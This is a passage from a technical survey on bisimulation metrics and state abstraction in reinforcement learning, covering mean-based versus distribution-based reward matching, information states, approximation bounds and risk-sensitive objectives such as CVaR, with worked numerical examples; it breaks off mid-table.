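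The two gaps are equal if the optimal transport plan moves all the probability in the same direction. For example, if one state pays 0 or 2 with equal probability and another pays 1 or 3, both gaps are 1. In the running example, the difference of means is 0 and the Wasserstein gap is 1, because upward and downward movements cancel in the difference of means, while the Wasserstein gap adds their sizes. Both states lead to u, so these are also the values of d(s,t). The two states have equal optimal values, so in this example the metric based on means exactly matches the difference in optimal value.

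A larger reward gap never makes the distance smaller in any round, so the value bound holds for both metrics. The Wasserstein version can be much looser, because the excess builds up over time. Suppose s and t each led back to itself instead of to u. At γ = 0.9, both would have value 10. The Wasserstein version of d(s,t) would solve d = 1 + 0.9d, giving d = 10, while the version based on means would still be 0.

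The metric is less sensitive to noise than distribution matching, which cannot merge any of the 1,000 states in the earlier example with mean reward 1 and different spreads c. The Wasserstein distance between two of these states is the difference between their values of c, so if c ranges from 0 to 1, five groups with ε = 0.1 can cover them all. If the metric uses the difference of means instead, all the distances are 0 and one group is enough.

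Losses that compare two sampled rewards, as in *MICo*, use a third quantity, whose average is at least as large as the Wasserstein gap.

### On-policy bisimulation

Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, one bad action that no sensible agent would take can make two states far apart. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this "pessimism". In a version of his example, two states each have actions a and b, and both actions return to the state where they were taken. In one state a gives a reward of K and b gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. At γ = 0.9 both states have an optimal value of 10K, but the distance between them is also 10K, so the distance can be arbitrarily large even when the optimal values are equal. This is partly because the metric matches actions by name. A looser version,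 lax bisimulation, would match a in one state with b in the other and give a distance of 0.

Castro's own solution is to compare states only under the actions of a given policy π. He first averages over those actions:

r^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) r̄(s,a)

P^π(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

The on-policy metric is then the fixed point of

d_π(s,t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ W(P^π(·|s), P^π(·|t)),

where d_π is again the cost of moving probability between states. The same induction as before, without the maximum, gives |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d_π(s,t). In the example with K, a policy that takes the paying action in each state makes the distance 0.

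There is no maximum over actions to compute, which matters for problems with continuous actions, such as robot control. If the transitions and the policy are also deterministic, each state has a single next state, so the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states. Castro used this to train neural networks on sampled transitions to predict distances, for agents already trained to play three Atari games. In Space Invaders, the predicted distance from the opening frame peaked when the agent destroyed an alien.

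The on-policy metric no longer guarantees anything about V∗ unless π is optimal. Suppose two states, g and h, each have an action "stay", which gives reward 0 and leads back to the same state, and an action "go", which leads to u and gives reward 1 from g and 0 from h. If π always stays, then d_π(g,h) = 0 and both states have value 0 under π, but V∗(g) = 1 and V∗(h) = 0.

This also contradicts a claim in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* that Q^π(s,a) varies no faster than d_π. Here Q^π is 1 for going from g and 0 for going from h, although the distance between g and h is 0. The claim fails for actions that the policy does not take. An agent needs the values of those actions to improve its policy, because it has to compare them with the actions it takes now.

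Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, show that d_π never exceeds 1/(1−γ) times the largest difference in r^π between any two states. If a policy earns the same average reward in every state, as it often does early in training when rewards are rare, all distances are 0. An encoder that reproduces these distances would give every state the same representation, so the agent could not use that representation to find a better policy.

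The metric also changes whenever the policy does, so an encoder trained alongside the policy has a target that keeps changing. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) bounds the change in the metric using the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. (The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.) Small policy updates therefore change the metric only a little.

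Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also cover the case where c_T is below γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this adds 2(γ−c_T)/((1−γ)(1−c_T)) to the bound. For γ = 0.9 and c_T = 0.5 the added term is 16, so the bound is uninformative, because values can differ by at most 10. The paper nevertheless reports surprisingly strong results with c_T below γ.

### Averaging over noise and averaging over actions

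The on-policy reward gap contains two averages that are easy to confuse because both reduce a spread of rewards to a single number. The expected reward r̄(s,a) averages over the randomness that remains after the agent chooses an action. The policy average r^π(s) then averages r̄(s,a) over the agent's choice of action.

To compare them, suppose s and t in the running example each have two actions, left and right, that do the same thing. A third state, m, gives a reward of 0 for left and 2 for right. All actions lead to u, and π picks left or right with equal probability.

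| | State s | State t | State m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for left | 1 | 0 or 2, with probability ½ each | 0 |
| Reward for right | 1 | 0 or 2, with probability ½ each | 2 |
| r̄ for left, right | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| r^π | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V^π | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V∗ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging over noise makes s and t equal, which is harmless because no policy can do better from one than from the other. The on-policy distance also averages over actions, so it is 0 for all three pairs. Treating m as equal to s and t is wrong for V∗, since an agent in m can always go right. The metric that uses the difference of means and takes the maximum over actions correctly puts s and t 0 apart and m 1 away from each of them.

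*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the on-policy reward gap because it can be 0 for states that differ. It proposes comparing the rewards of individual actions before averaging. The criticism is correct for m, where the averaging is over actions. It does not show a problem with using r̄, since s and t have the same value under every policy.

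Matching whole reward distributions would not solve the problem either if it pools the rewards of all the actions that the policy takes. Under π, both t and m give a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so their pooled reward distributions are identical and the Wasserstein gap between them is 0. The comparison would merge t with m even though their optimal values differ, and it would separate s from t, which have the same optimal value. State m differs because the agent controls which reward it gets there, and a comparison can detect this only if it keeps the actions separate.

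### Extensions since 2025

The metric originally compared states within one process. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the fixed-point definition to pairs of states from different processes and show that the distance bounds the difference between the states' optimal values. This is useful for transferring a policy, for example from a simulator to a real machine. Their metric is symmetric and satisfies a triangle inequality in which the intermediate state can belong to a third process. They also bound the distance between a state and its copy in a changed process. If only the rewards change, by at most 0.01 each, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.1. Their follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), develops the theory for policy transfer, merging states and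 estimation from samples.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) uses a distance between state-action pairs. Its groupings are soft, so a state can belong to several groups with different probabilities. It bounds the error in V∗ by 1/(1−γ) times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error depends on the distances between the pairs that the grouping treats as similar. This leads to a training rule in which the agent starts with a coarse grouping and refines it once the learning error has fallen to the level of the abstraction error.

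*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) builds on the on-policy metric to measure how consistently language-model agents behave. It writes the reward as a single number for each state, while the work on several processes and on soft groupings uses one for each state and action. The bounds on V∗ in those two settings still hold for random rewards if r̄ replaces the fixed reward.

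## Why equal expected rewards preserve optimal values: the argument from 2003 to 2024

The value bound for bisimulation metrics implies that two states at distance 0 have the same optimal value, and its proof uses only the mean of each reward distribution. Researchers who group states meanwhile wrote the reward as a single number for each state and action. When rewards are random, that number is normally the mean, so many of them were already matching only expected rewards. In 2024, Ni and colleagues explicitly compared this with matching reward distributions.

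### One number for each state and action

*SMDP Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2003) studies homomorphisms, which map a decision process onto a smaller one while preserving its rewards and transitions. A homomorphism can rename actions differently in each state, which lets it merge mirror-image states like the two rooms in the earlier example. The paper defines R(s,a) as the expected reward for taking action a in state s, so state-action pairs with the same image must have the same expected reward. Such pairs then have the same optimal value, and an optimal policy for the smaller process gives one for the original. Without the renaming, this is bisimulation that matches only expected rewards. Castro and colleagues required whole reward distributions to match in 2009.

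*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) unified five rules for grouping states. The strictest, model-irrelevance, groups two states if they have the same rewards and the same probability of moving into each class. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) treats it as another name for stochastic bisimulation. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a follow-up by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes R only as "a bounded reward function", which could mean a fixed reward or the mean of a random one. The optimal values are the same either way, but the description doesn't settle whether two random rewards with equal means count as equal.

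In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) call two states bisimilar if they have the same expected reward and equivalent distributions over the next bisimilar states. Their example is a dishwashing robot, for which two kitchens with different wallpaper are the same state. They credit the formal definition to Givan, Dean and Greig, and treat the use of expected rewards as the ordinary reading of that definition, not as a relaxation.

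### Information states

A general proof that covers random rewards and hidden states came from Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. They ask which functions φ of the history h keep enough information to choose actions optimally. They call z = φ(h) an information state if it satisfies two conditions for every history and action:

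(P1) E[r | h,a] = E[r | z,a]

(P2) P(z′ | h,a) = P(z′ | z,a)

P1 requires that z determine the expected reward, and P2 requires that z determine the distribution of the next information state z′. Neither condition involves any other property of the reward distribution.

One of their examples is a machine that costs more to run as it wears out. The agent can keep running the machine without seeing its condition, or pay to stop and inspect it, and then repair or replace it. The information state pairs the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement with the time since then. The running cost is still random given this pair, because the current wear is unknown, but P1 concerns only the mean cost. The history in this theory consists of past observations and actions, not past rewards, so the agent cannot work out the wear from the costs.

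P2 does not require z to predict the next observation. Suppose the state has two parts that evolve independently, and only the first affects the reward. The first part alone satisfies P1 and P2, although it contains no information about the second, which the agent also observes. Subramanian and colleagues compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that tries to predict everything it sees gets stuck watching a screen of random images.

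Their Theorem 5 covers problems that end after T steps, without discounting. It states that the optimal action values of the original problem equal those of the smaller problem, whose states are the values of z. The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose the claim holds at step t + 1, so that the best value obtainable from a history h′ is V̄(z′), which depends only on z′ = φ(h′). Then at step t,

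Q(h,a) = E[r + V̄(z′) | h,a] = E[r + V̄(z′) | z,a].

The second equality uses P1 for the reward and P2 for V̄(z′). The right-hand side is the action value in the smaller problem, and taking the maximum over actions gives equal state values. An optimal policy for the smaller problem is therefore optimal in the original.

A problem that never ends has no last step to start from. For this case, Theorem 25 assumes that all rewards lie in a fixed interval and that the conditions hold in the same form at every time step. Its proof cuts the problem off after T steps and applies Theorem 5 to those steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 50 contribute at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05, and this error goes to zero as T grows.

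### Pairs of states or an encoder

Ni and colleagues use the same two conditions and call them RP and ZP. RP requires the expected reward to be a function of φ(h) and a, and ZP requires the same of the distribution of the next representation. In an appendix, they explain that earlier definitions of bisimulation assumed fixed rewards or, in the case of Castro and colleagues, required whole reward distributions to match. They write that "the requirement can indeed be relaxed" to equal expected rewards, and credit Subramanian and colleagues with showing that this preserves optimal values. They relax the reward condition in the same way for representations that predict the next observation. Their history leaves out Ravindran and Barto, whose definition used expected rewards from the start.

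Older definitions compare two histories. If φ gives them the same representation, they must have the same expected reward and the same distribution over next representations for every action. RP and ZP instead compare a history with its own representation. Ni and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent.

If the expected reward is a function of φ(h) and a, then two histories with the same φ(h) have the same expected reward for each action, and likewise for the next representation. Conversely, if all histories with representation z have the same expected reward for action a, we can define R_z(z,a) as that shared value. This gives the expected reward as a function of z and a, as RP requires. The same construction gives ZP.

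The two forms suggest different ways to train an encoder. The pairwise form leads to losses that compare two states, while RP and ZP lead to losses that check predictions against a single transition. ZP alone would be useless, because an encoder that gives every state the same representation satisfies it. RP rules this out unless all states really do have the same expected rewards. (Ni and colleagues also show that RP follows if ZP holds and Q∗ is a function of the representation.)

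### The proof for a discounted process

For an MDP with visible states, the whole argument fits in a few lines. Suppose a grouping of the states has the property that any two states s and t in the same class satisfy

r̄(s,a) = r̄(t,a) and P(c|s,a) = P(c|t,a)

for every action a and class c. Then V∗ and Q∗ are the same for all members of a class, and solving the smaller process gives an optimal policy for the original.

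The proof follows value iteration, starting from V₀ = 0:

V_{n+1}(s) = max over a of [ r̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_n(s′) ].

The claim is that every V_n is constant on classes. V₀ is, because it is 0 everywhere. Now suppose V_n is constant on classes, and write v_n(c) for its value on class c. Collecting the next states by class gives

Σ P(s′|s,a) V_n(s′) = Σ P(c|s,a) v_n(c),

where the second sum runs over classes. If s and t are in the same class, P(c|s,a) = P(c|t,a), so this sum is the same for both. Their expected rewards are also the same, so the whole bracket agrees for every action, and so does its maximum. Hence V_{n+1}(s) = V_{n+1}(t), which completes the induction.

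Since γ is below 1, V_n converges to V∗, so V∗ is constant on classes too. Putting V∗ into the bracket shows that, for each action, Q∗ is also constant on classes. In the smaller process, each class c has the expected reward and transition probabilities that its members share. Value iteration there produces the same numbers v_n(c), so its optimal values are those of the original. A policy that takes the best action for each state's class is optimal in the original process, because that action has the largest Q∗ there.

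The same induction works for a fixed policy that has the same action probabilities in every state of a class, with the policy's average over actions in place of the maximum.

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The agent maximises the expected discounted return. Other objectives can depend on the spread of the rewards.
- The discount factor γ is below 1.
- Every reward distribution has a finite mean. Suppose a reward is 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each k adds 1 to the mean, which is therefore infinite, and the Bellman equation cannot distinguish this reward from the same one with 100 added.
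- Given everything the agent knows, the mean reward depends only on the current state and action.

With finitely many states and actions, the proof above requires no further assumptions. It allows rewards with Gaussian noise, which Subramanian and colleagues exclude by making the stronger assumption that rewards lie in a fixed interval.

The proof does not assume that the reward and the next state are independent. In the two states from the discussion of Castro and colleagues, an action leads to class A or B with equal probability. One state gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches A and 0 if it reaches B, and the other does the opposite. Suppose A has value 10, B has value 0, and γ = 0.9. The reward plus the discounted value is then 1 + 9 = 10 or 0 + 0 = 0 from the first state, and 0 + 9 = 9 or 1 + 0 = 1 from the second. The two outcomes differ by 10 in the first case and by 8 in the second,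 but the mean is 5 in both.

### Seven states that become three

In the running example, the theorem allows s and t to merge, and value iteration gives 1 to both states in every round.

In a larger example with choices, a trader with one cargo moves between six towns. In each town, the trader can sell, which ends the problem, or move on, which pays nothing. The trader learns the price only after deciding to sell.

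| Town | Price | Mean price | Next town after moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 4 | B1 |
| A2 | 0 or 8, with probability ½ each | 4 | B3 |
| A3 | 2 with probability ¾, 10 with ¼ | 4 | B1 or B2, with probability ½ each |
| B1 | 2 | 2 | A1 or B2, with probability ½ each |
| B2 | 0 or 4, with probability ½ each | 2 | A2 or B1, with probability ½ each |
| B3 | 1 or 3, with probability ½ each | 2 | A1 or A3, with probability ¼ each, or B3 with ½ |

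All six price distributions differ, so distribution matching merges no states and leaves seven classes, counting the end of the problem as a state. Under expectation matching, the A towns start in one class and the B towns in another. Moving on from an A town always leads to a B town, and moving on from a B town leads to either type with probability ½. Neither class needs splitting, so three classes are enough.

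With γ = 0.9, value iteration gives the following:

| Round | Each A town | Each B town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.16 |
| Limit | 4 | 3.27 |

The trader should sell in any A town and move on from any B town. Value iteration on all seven states gives the same numbers in every round, as the proof requires.

The reduction can be much larger. *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a grid with 30 rows and 3 columns, in which every action in one column gives a reward of 1 and all other actions give 0. Merging the cells of each column reduces the 90 states to 3. Suppose that moves always succeed, and that we add noise to the rewards of 1 so that each of the 30 cells in that column still gives 1 on average but has a different spread. As in the earlier example with 1,000 states, distribution matching separates those 30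 cells and then the cells that lead to them. It ends with 90 classes, while expectation matching still needs only 3.

### Why the next state cannot be averaged

The mean is enough for the reward but not for the next representation. Ni and colleagues use EZP for the weaker condition that φ(h) and a determine the expected next representation, but not necessarily its distribution. EZP and RP together do not preserve values.

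Suppose the representation is a single number. Three states have representations 0, 1 and 2. Each has one action, which leads back to the same state, with rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. At γ = 0.9, their values are 0, 2 and 10. Two more states, p and q, give no reward. State p always leads to the state at 1, and q leads to the state at 0 or the state at 2, with probability ½ each. Suppose the encoder gives p and q the same representation, 5. Their rewards are equal, and the mean next representation is 1 for both. But V∗(p) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while V∗(q) = 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 10) = 4.5.

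The running example used these same numbers as rewards. A certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 were interchangeable there because the return adds rewards up. Here the numbers are representations, which affect the return only through V, and V need not be linear. It rises by 2 from 0 to 1 and by 8 from 1 to 2, so an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth more than a certain 1.

Here too, the induction needs only equal means of V(z′). But V is unknown until the problem is solved, so the safe course is to require equal means for every function of the next class. This is the same as requiring equal probabilities for each class, because the function that is 1 on class c and 0 elsewhere has mean P(c|s,a).

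EZP is enough, however, when V is linear in the representation, meaning V(z) = w·z for some weight vector w, because the mean of w·z′ is then w times the mean of z′. In the example, raising the reward of the middle state from 0.2 to 0.5 gives it a value of 5. The values are then 5z, and both p and q have value 4.5.

Ni and colleagues list a 2020 method by Lucas Lehnert and Michael Littman as one that satisfies RP and EZP. The method uses successor features, the expected discounted sum of the representations z that the agent will visit under a policy. If the expected reward is linear in z, the policy's value is linear in its successor features. If the mean next representation is also linear in the current z, then so are the successor features, and therefore the value.

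This argument applies to one policy at a time, and the optimal value can still be nonlinear in z. For example, suppose each of the three states has two actions that both lead back to the same state. Left gives rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 in the states at 0, 1 and 2, and right gives 0, 0.5 and 1. Always going left has value 10 − 5z and always going right has value 5z, both linear. The best policy goes left at 0 and right at 2, so the optimal values are 10, 5 and 10. Then V∗(p) is 4.5 and V∗(q) is 9, although p and q have equal values under each of the two fixed policies.

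Linearity is guaranteed if the representation is a one-hot vector, with 1 for the current class and 0 for every other class, because every function of the class is linear in that vector. But the mean of the next vector gives the probability of each next class, so in this case EZP is the same condition as ZP.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, also use linearity, but to relate two processes. They call two Markov chains homomorphic if their value functions are linearly related, and look for ways to group states so that the best policy for the smaller process is also optimal in the original.

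### From equal distributions to equal optimal actions

Expectation matching lies between distribution matching and two looser rules, one that groups states with the same Q∗ for every action and one that groups states with the same optimal action. Each rule merges at least as many states as the one before it, because equal distributions have equal means, equal means with the transition condition give equal Q∗ by the proof above, and states with the same Q∗ for every action have the same optimal actions. Li and colleagues established this hierarchy for MDPs, and Ni and colleagues extended it to histories.

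None of the steps can be reversed. To show this, let every state have two actions, left and right, which do the same thing in s and t. Add three states, with γ = 0.9:

- In state q₁, both actions pay 0.1 and lead to s. Its value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.
- In state j, left pays 1, right pays 0, and both lead to u.
- In state k, left pays 5, right pays 0, and both lead to u.

| Pair | Distribution matching | Expectation matching | Equal Q∗ | Same optimal action |
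|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | separate | merged | merged | merged |
| s and q₁ | separate | separate | merged | merged |
| j and k | separate | separate | separate | merged |

States s and q₁ collect the same total reward, but at different times. States j and k have the same best action but very different payoffs.

Merging states with equal Q∗ is safe. In the smaller process, the action value of a class is a weighted average of its members' action values, which are all equal, so the weights do not matter. If states share only their optimal action, merging them can make the agent choose the wrong action in another state. Suppose a further state x lets the agent go left to j, which is worth 1, for a reward of 0.5, or right to k, which is worth 5, for a reward of 0. Left is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and right is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If j and k merge with equal weights, the merged class is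 worth 3. Left then appears to be worth 0.5 + 2.7 = 3.2 and right only 2.7, so the agent goes left and gives up 3.1 in x, though it still acts correctly in j and k.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a grid world whose states have four features: a colour, a counter, and the coordinates x and y. Grouping states by Q∗ keeps the colour and both coordinates. An intermediate rule, which groups states with the same optimal action and the same value for that action, keeps only the coordinates. Grouping by the optimal action alone keeps only x. This gives the smallest process, but solving it leads to a suboptimal policy.

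The rules also have different effects when the agent learns from samples. The Q-learning algorithm moves its estimate of an action's value a little towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If s and t share one estimate, the observed rewards are a mixture of 0s, 1s and 2s. Their average is 1 however often the agent visits each state, so the estimate settles on the correct value. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning finds an optimal policy with model-irrelevance and with equal Q∗, but can settle on a suboptimal one when the grouping requires only the same optimal action.

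The looser rules require solving a problem first, but the results can help with other problems. Jong and Stone, who proposed grouping by the optimal action in 2005, suggest finding out which features are irrelevant in easy problems and ignoring them in harder ones. Walsh and colleagues do this for all five rules, keeping a feature if it matters in any of the small problems they have solved. Their guarantees assume that they have solved enough small problems to represent the new one.

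### When the conditions hold only approximately

An encoder learned from data will not satisfy P1 and P2 exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore allow two errors. Suppose a model predicts the expected reward as r̂(z,a) and the next representation with probabilities P̂(z′|z,a). The reward error is at most ε if

|E[r | h,a] − r̂(φ(h),a)| ≤ ε

for every history and action. The transition error is at most δ if the distance between the true distribution of z′ and the predicted one is never more than δ. They measure this distance by choosing a set of functions and finding the largest difference between the two distributions in the mean of any function in the set. If the set contains all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between representations, this is the Wasserstein distance.

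Their Theorem 27 bounds the difference between the true optimal values and the optimal values of the model by

α = (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ).

Here ρ measures how sharply the model's optimal value function V̂ varies with z. For the Wasserstein distance, it is the largest change in V̂ per unit of distance. An agent that follows the model's best policy loses at most 2α compared with the optimum.

The proof splits the error in an action value into three parts. The reward prediction contributes at most ε. The values of later histories are off by at most α, which discounting reduces to γα. Errors in the transition probabilities change the mean of V̂ by at most ρδ, or γρδ after discounting. So α = ε + γρδ + γα, and solving for α gives the bound.

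For example, take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 5. Then α = (0.01 + 0.045)/0.1 = 0.55, and the policy loses at most 1.1, where the largest possible value is 10. Most of this bound comes from the transition error. If the transitions were exact, the loss would be at most 0.2.

Subramanian and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which replaces ρδ with the largest actual error in the predicted mean of V̂(z′). Errors in the transition probabilities that leave this mean unchanged add nothing to this bound. The version with δ is easier to use during training because it does not require V̂.

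When the distance is total variation, which in their convention is the sum of the absolute differences in probability without the usual factor of ½, the bound on the policy's loss becomes

2ε/(1−γ) + γδ·span(r)/(1−γ)²,

where span(r) is the difference between the largest and smallest reward. The corresponding bound from Abel and colleagues, for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, grows as 1/(1−γ)³. At γ = 0.99, the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) is 100.

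ε measures only the error in the mean reward, so noise in the rewards does not affect it. If an encoder merges s and t and the model predicts a reward of 1, then ε = 0. If the model instead had to predict the whole reward distribution, ε would be the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions. The reward distributions of s and t are 1 apart, so any single prediction is at least 0.5 from one of them. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound would allow an error of 5 in the values of s and t, which are both exactly 1.

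## What is lost when only the mean reward is matched

Matching expected rewards is enough for an agent that maximises its expected discounted return. In 2009 Castro and colleagues kept the whole reward distribution anyway, because its variance might matter. An agent may need more than the mean reward if it wants to avoid risk, or if its rewards carry information about a hidden state. Noisy rewards can also slow learning without changing the best policy.

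### Agents that avoid risk

A risk measure assigns a number to each probability distribution of the return, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest number. The expected return is the risk-neutral choice. A risk-sensitive measure depends on more than the mean. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use two common examples:

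- The mean-variance criterion is the mean of the return minus λ times its variance, with λ above 0.
- The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. At τ = 1 it is the mean.

In the running example, s always gives 1, while t gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The two states have the same mean return and differ on everything else:

| | State s | State t |
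|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at level 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The worst three quarters of outcomes for t are a return of 0 with probability 0.5 and a return of 2 with probability 0.25, so their average is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

This matters when the agent has to choose between s and t. Suppose that in some earlier state, left leads to s and right leads to t, with no immediate reward. At γ = 0.9 and level 0.5, left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 0. If the grouping merges s and t, both actions lead to the same class, so the agent cannot tell from the smaller process that left is better.

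Some objectives depend only on the worst case. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, study agents that minimise the largest possible cost, as the operator of a power system might. These agents know which disturbances are possible but not how likely they are. If the numbers in the running example were costs, the worst case would be 1 in s and 2 in t. A third state that costs 0 with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.01 would have the same worst case as t. For this objective, expectation matching wrongly merges s and t, and distribution matching needlessly separates t from the third state.

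### Planning in a model that gets only the means right

Kastner and colleagues ask when an agent can plan in a simplified model of its environment, made up of reward distributions and transition probabilities, and still behave well in the real one. They start from proper value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2021. A model has this property if every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, so any policy that maximises the expected return in the model also does so in the environment. Replacing each random reward with its mean always gives such a model.

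Their example has one state and two actions, with γ = ½. Action a always gives a reward of 0, and action b gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the agent always takes b, its return is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions give 0 is value equivalent to this environment, because every policy has value 0 in both. In the environment, an agent that maximises CVaR should always take a. In the model, all policies have the same CVaR, so the agent may choose b. The CVaR of always taking b is −2(1−τ), so this mistake lowers CVaR by 0.2 at τ = 0.9 and by 1.5 at τ = 0.25, where the agent is more cautious.

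Kastner and colleagues prove that every risk-sensitive measure has this problem. Planning in value-equivalent models is always safe only for measures that are increasing functions of the mean. To see why, suppose a measure gives different values to two distributions with the same mean, such as the reward distributions of s and t. Take a process with one state, two actions and γ = 0, where each action gives a reward from one of the two distributions. A model that replaces each reward with its mean is value equivalent, and its two actions are equally good, but in the environment one action is worse by that measure.

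They also give a lower bound on the loss for risk measures, such as CVaR, that average the outcomes using weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best. If the best fraction ε of outcomes gets a weight of at most δ, the stated bound is ε(1 − δ(1−ε)) times the largest possible return. This can't be right in general, because the plain mean gives every outcome a weight of 1, and the formula then gives a positive loss where the true loss is 0. Redoing the calculation for their example gives a factor of ε(1−δ), which is 0 for the mean and agrees with their formula for CVaR.

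Kastner and colleagues propose distribution equivalence, which requires every policy to have the same return distribution in the model as in the environment. Any risk measure then has the same value for a given policy in both, so the best policy under that measure in the model is also best in the environment. But a computer can't represent arbitrary distributions exactly, and Kastner and colleagues consider such models intractable to learn.

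Kastner and colleagues propose matching a short list of statistics of the return, such as its mean and mean square. Matching only the mean is value equivalence. Planning in the model is safe for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of the matched statistics. It is also safe for the mean-variance criterion if the model matches the mean and mean square, since the criterion depends only on those two. The mean and mean square do not determine CVaR, however. A return of 0 or 2 with equal probability has mean 1 and variance 1, and so does a return of 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. At level 0.5, the CVaR is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Kastner and colleagues leave open how well a given list of statistics works for risk measures that it does not cover.

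### Experiments with CVaR

Kastner and colleagues run their first experiments in three small grid worlds. In one, an agent must cross four rooms to reach a goal, and on each step it slips in a random direction with probability 0.2. Certain "risky" cells give a small reward if the agent moves as intended and a large penalty if it slips. Their mean reward is slightly positive, so a risk-neutral agent walks through them and a cautious one goes around. In the other two grids, the agent must avoid falling off a cliff or into holes in a frozen lake.

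For each grid, they learned a value-equivalent model, one that matches the mean and mean square of the return, and a conventional model fitted to the observed transitions. The first two were trained to match 1,000 randomly chosen policies. They planned for CVaR in each model and measured the resulting policies' CVaR at level 0.5 in the real grid, repeating the learning 20 times. The model that matches the mean and mean square did better than the value-equivalent model in all three grids, although these two statistics do not determine CVaR.

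A larger experiment uses American call options, which give the holder the right to buy a stock at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. The agent sees the stock price and the time left, and decides when to exercise the option. Kastner and colleagues trained on simulated prices and tested on real prices of ten Dow Jones stocks from 2016 to 2019. They added their model to an existing risk-sensitive algorithm and trained agents for ten CVaR levels, each with only 10,000 steps of experience. This improved results at every level below about 0.8. Adding a value-equivalent model instead gave poor results at low levels, as the theory predicts. Their model's advantage over the conventional model grew when they added irrelevant dimensions to the problem, because the conventional model uses part of its capacity to predict them.

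These results cover policies whose choice depends only on the current state. This restriction matters for risk-sensitive objectives, where the best policy may depend on past rewards. An agent that has already collected a large reward can reasonably take a gamble that it should refuse if it has collected nothing. Kastner and colleagues note that there may be no best policy among those that use only the current state. They prove a weaker guarantee for this case: if one policy is at least as good as another from every state in a distribution-equivalent model, the same is true in the environment.

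A common solution is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. In *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2024), each policy that uses the history corresponds to a policy in the enlarged process that uses only the current state, and both give the same distribution of total reward.

For CVaR, the agent can fix a target b and minimise the expected amount by which its return falls short of b. The state then includes the remaining target, which changes from b to (b − r)/γ after a reward r. Suppose b = 1. From s, the agent moves to u with a remaining target of 0. From t, it moves to u with a remaining target of 1/γ or −1/γ. The expected shortfall is 0 from s and ½ from t. Because the spread of the reward now shows up as a difference in the next state, the transition condition separates s from t without comparing reward distributions.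 The theorem about expected rewards applies again to the larger process whose states include the remaining target.

Later work has also moved from single models to reusable ones. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) learns a model for each policy that can predict the policy's return distribution under reward functions not seen in training. In a windy grid world, the models correctly predicted that one policy had the better mean return under a new reward function and another had the better CVaR at level 0.4. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to rewards that are themselves random, for example because they come from noisy human judgments. Two policies can then have the same expected return but very different risks.

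### Rewards that are correlated with the next state

Matching reward distributions, as Castro and colleagues do, is not always enough in a bisimulation for risk-averse agents. Their guarantee assumes that the reward and the next state are independent given the state and action. If they are correlated, two matched states can have very different risks.

Suppose states c and d each have a single action, which gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability and leads to state A or B with equal probability. State A then gives a reward of 1, state B gives −1, and all later rewards are 0. In c, a reward of 1 always comes with a move to A and a reward of −1 with a move to B. In d, this pairing is reversed.

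| | State c | State d |
|---|---|---|
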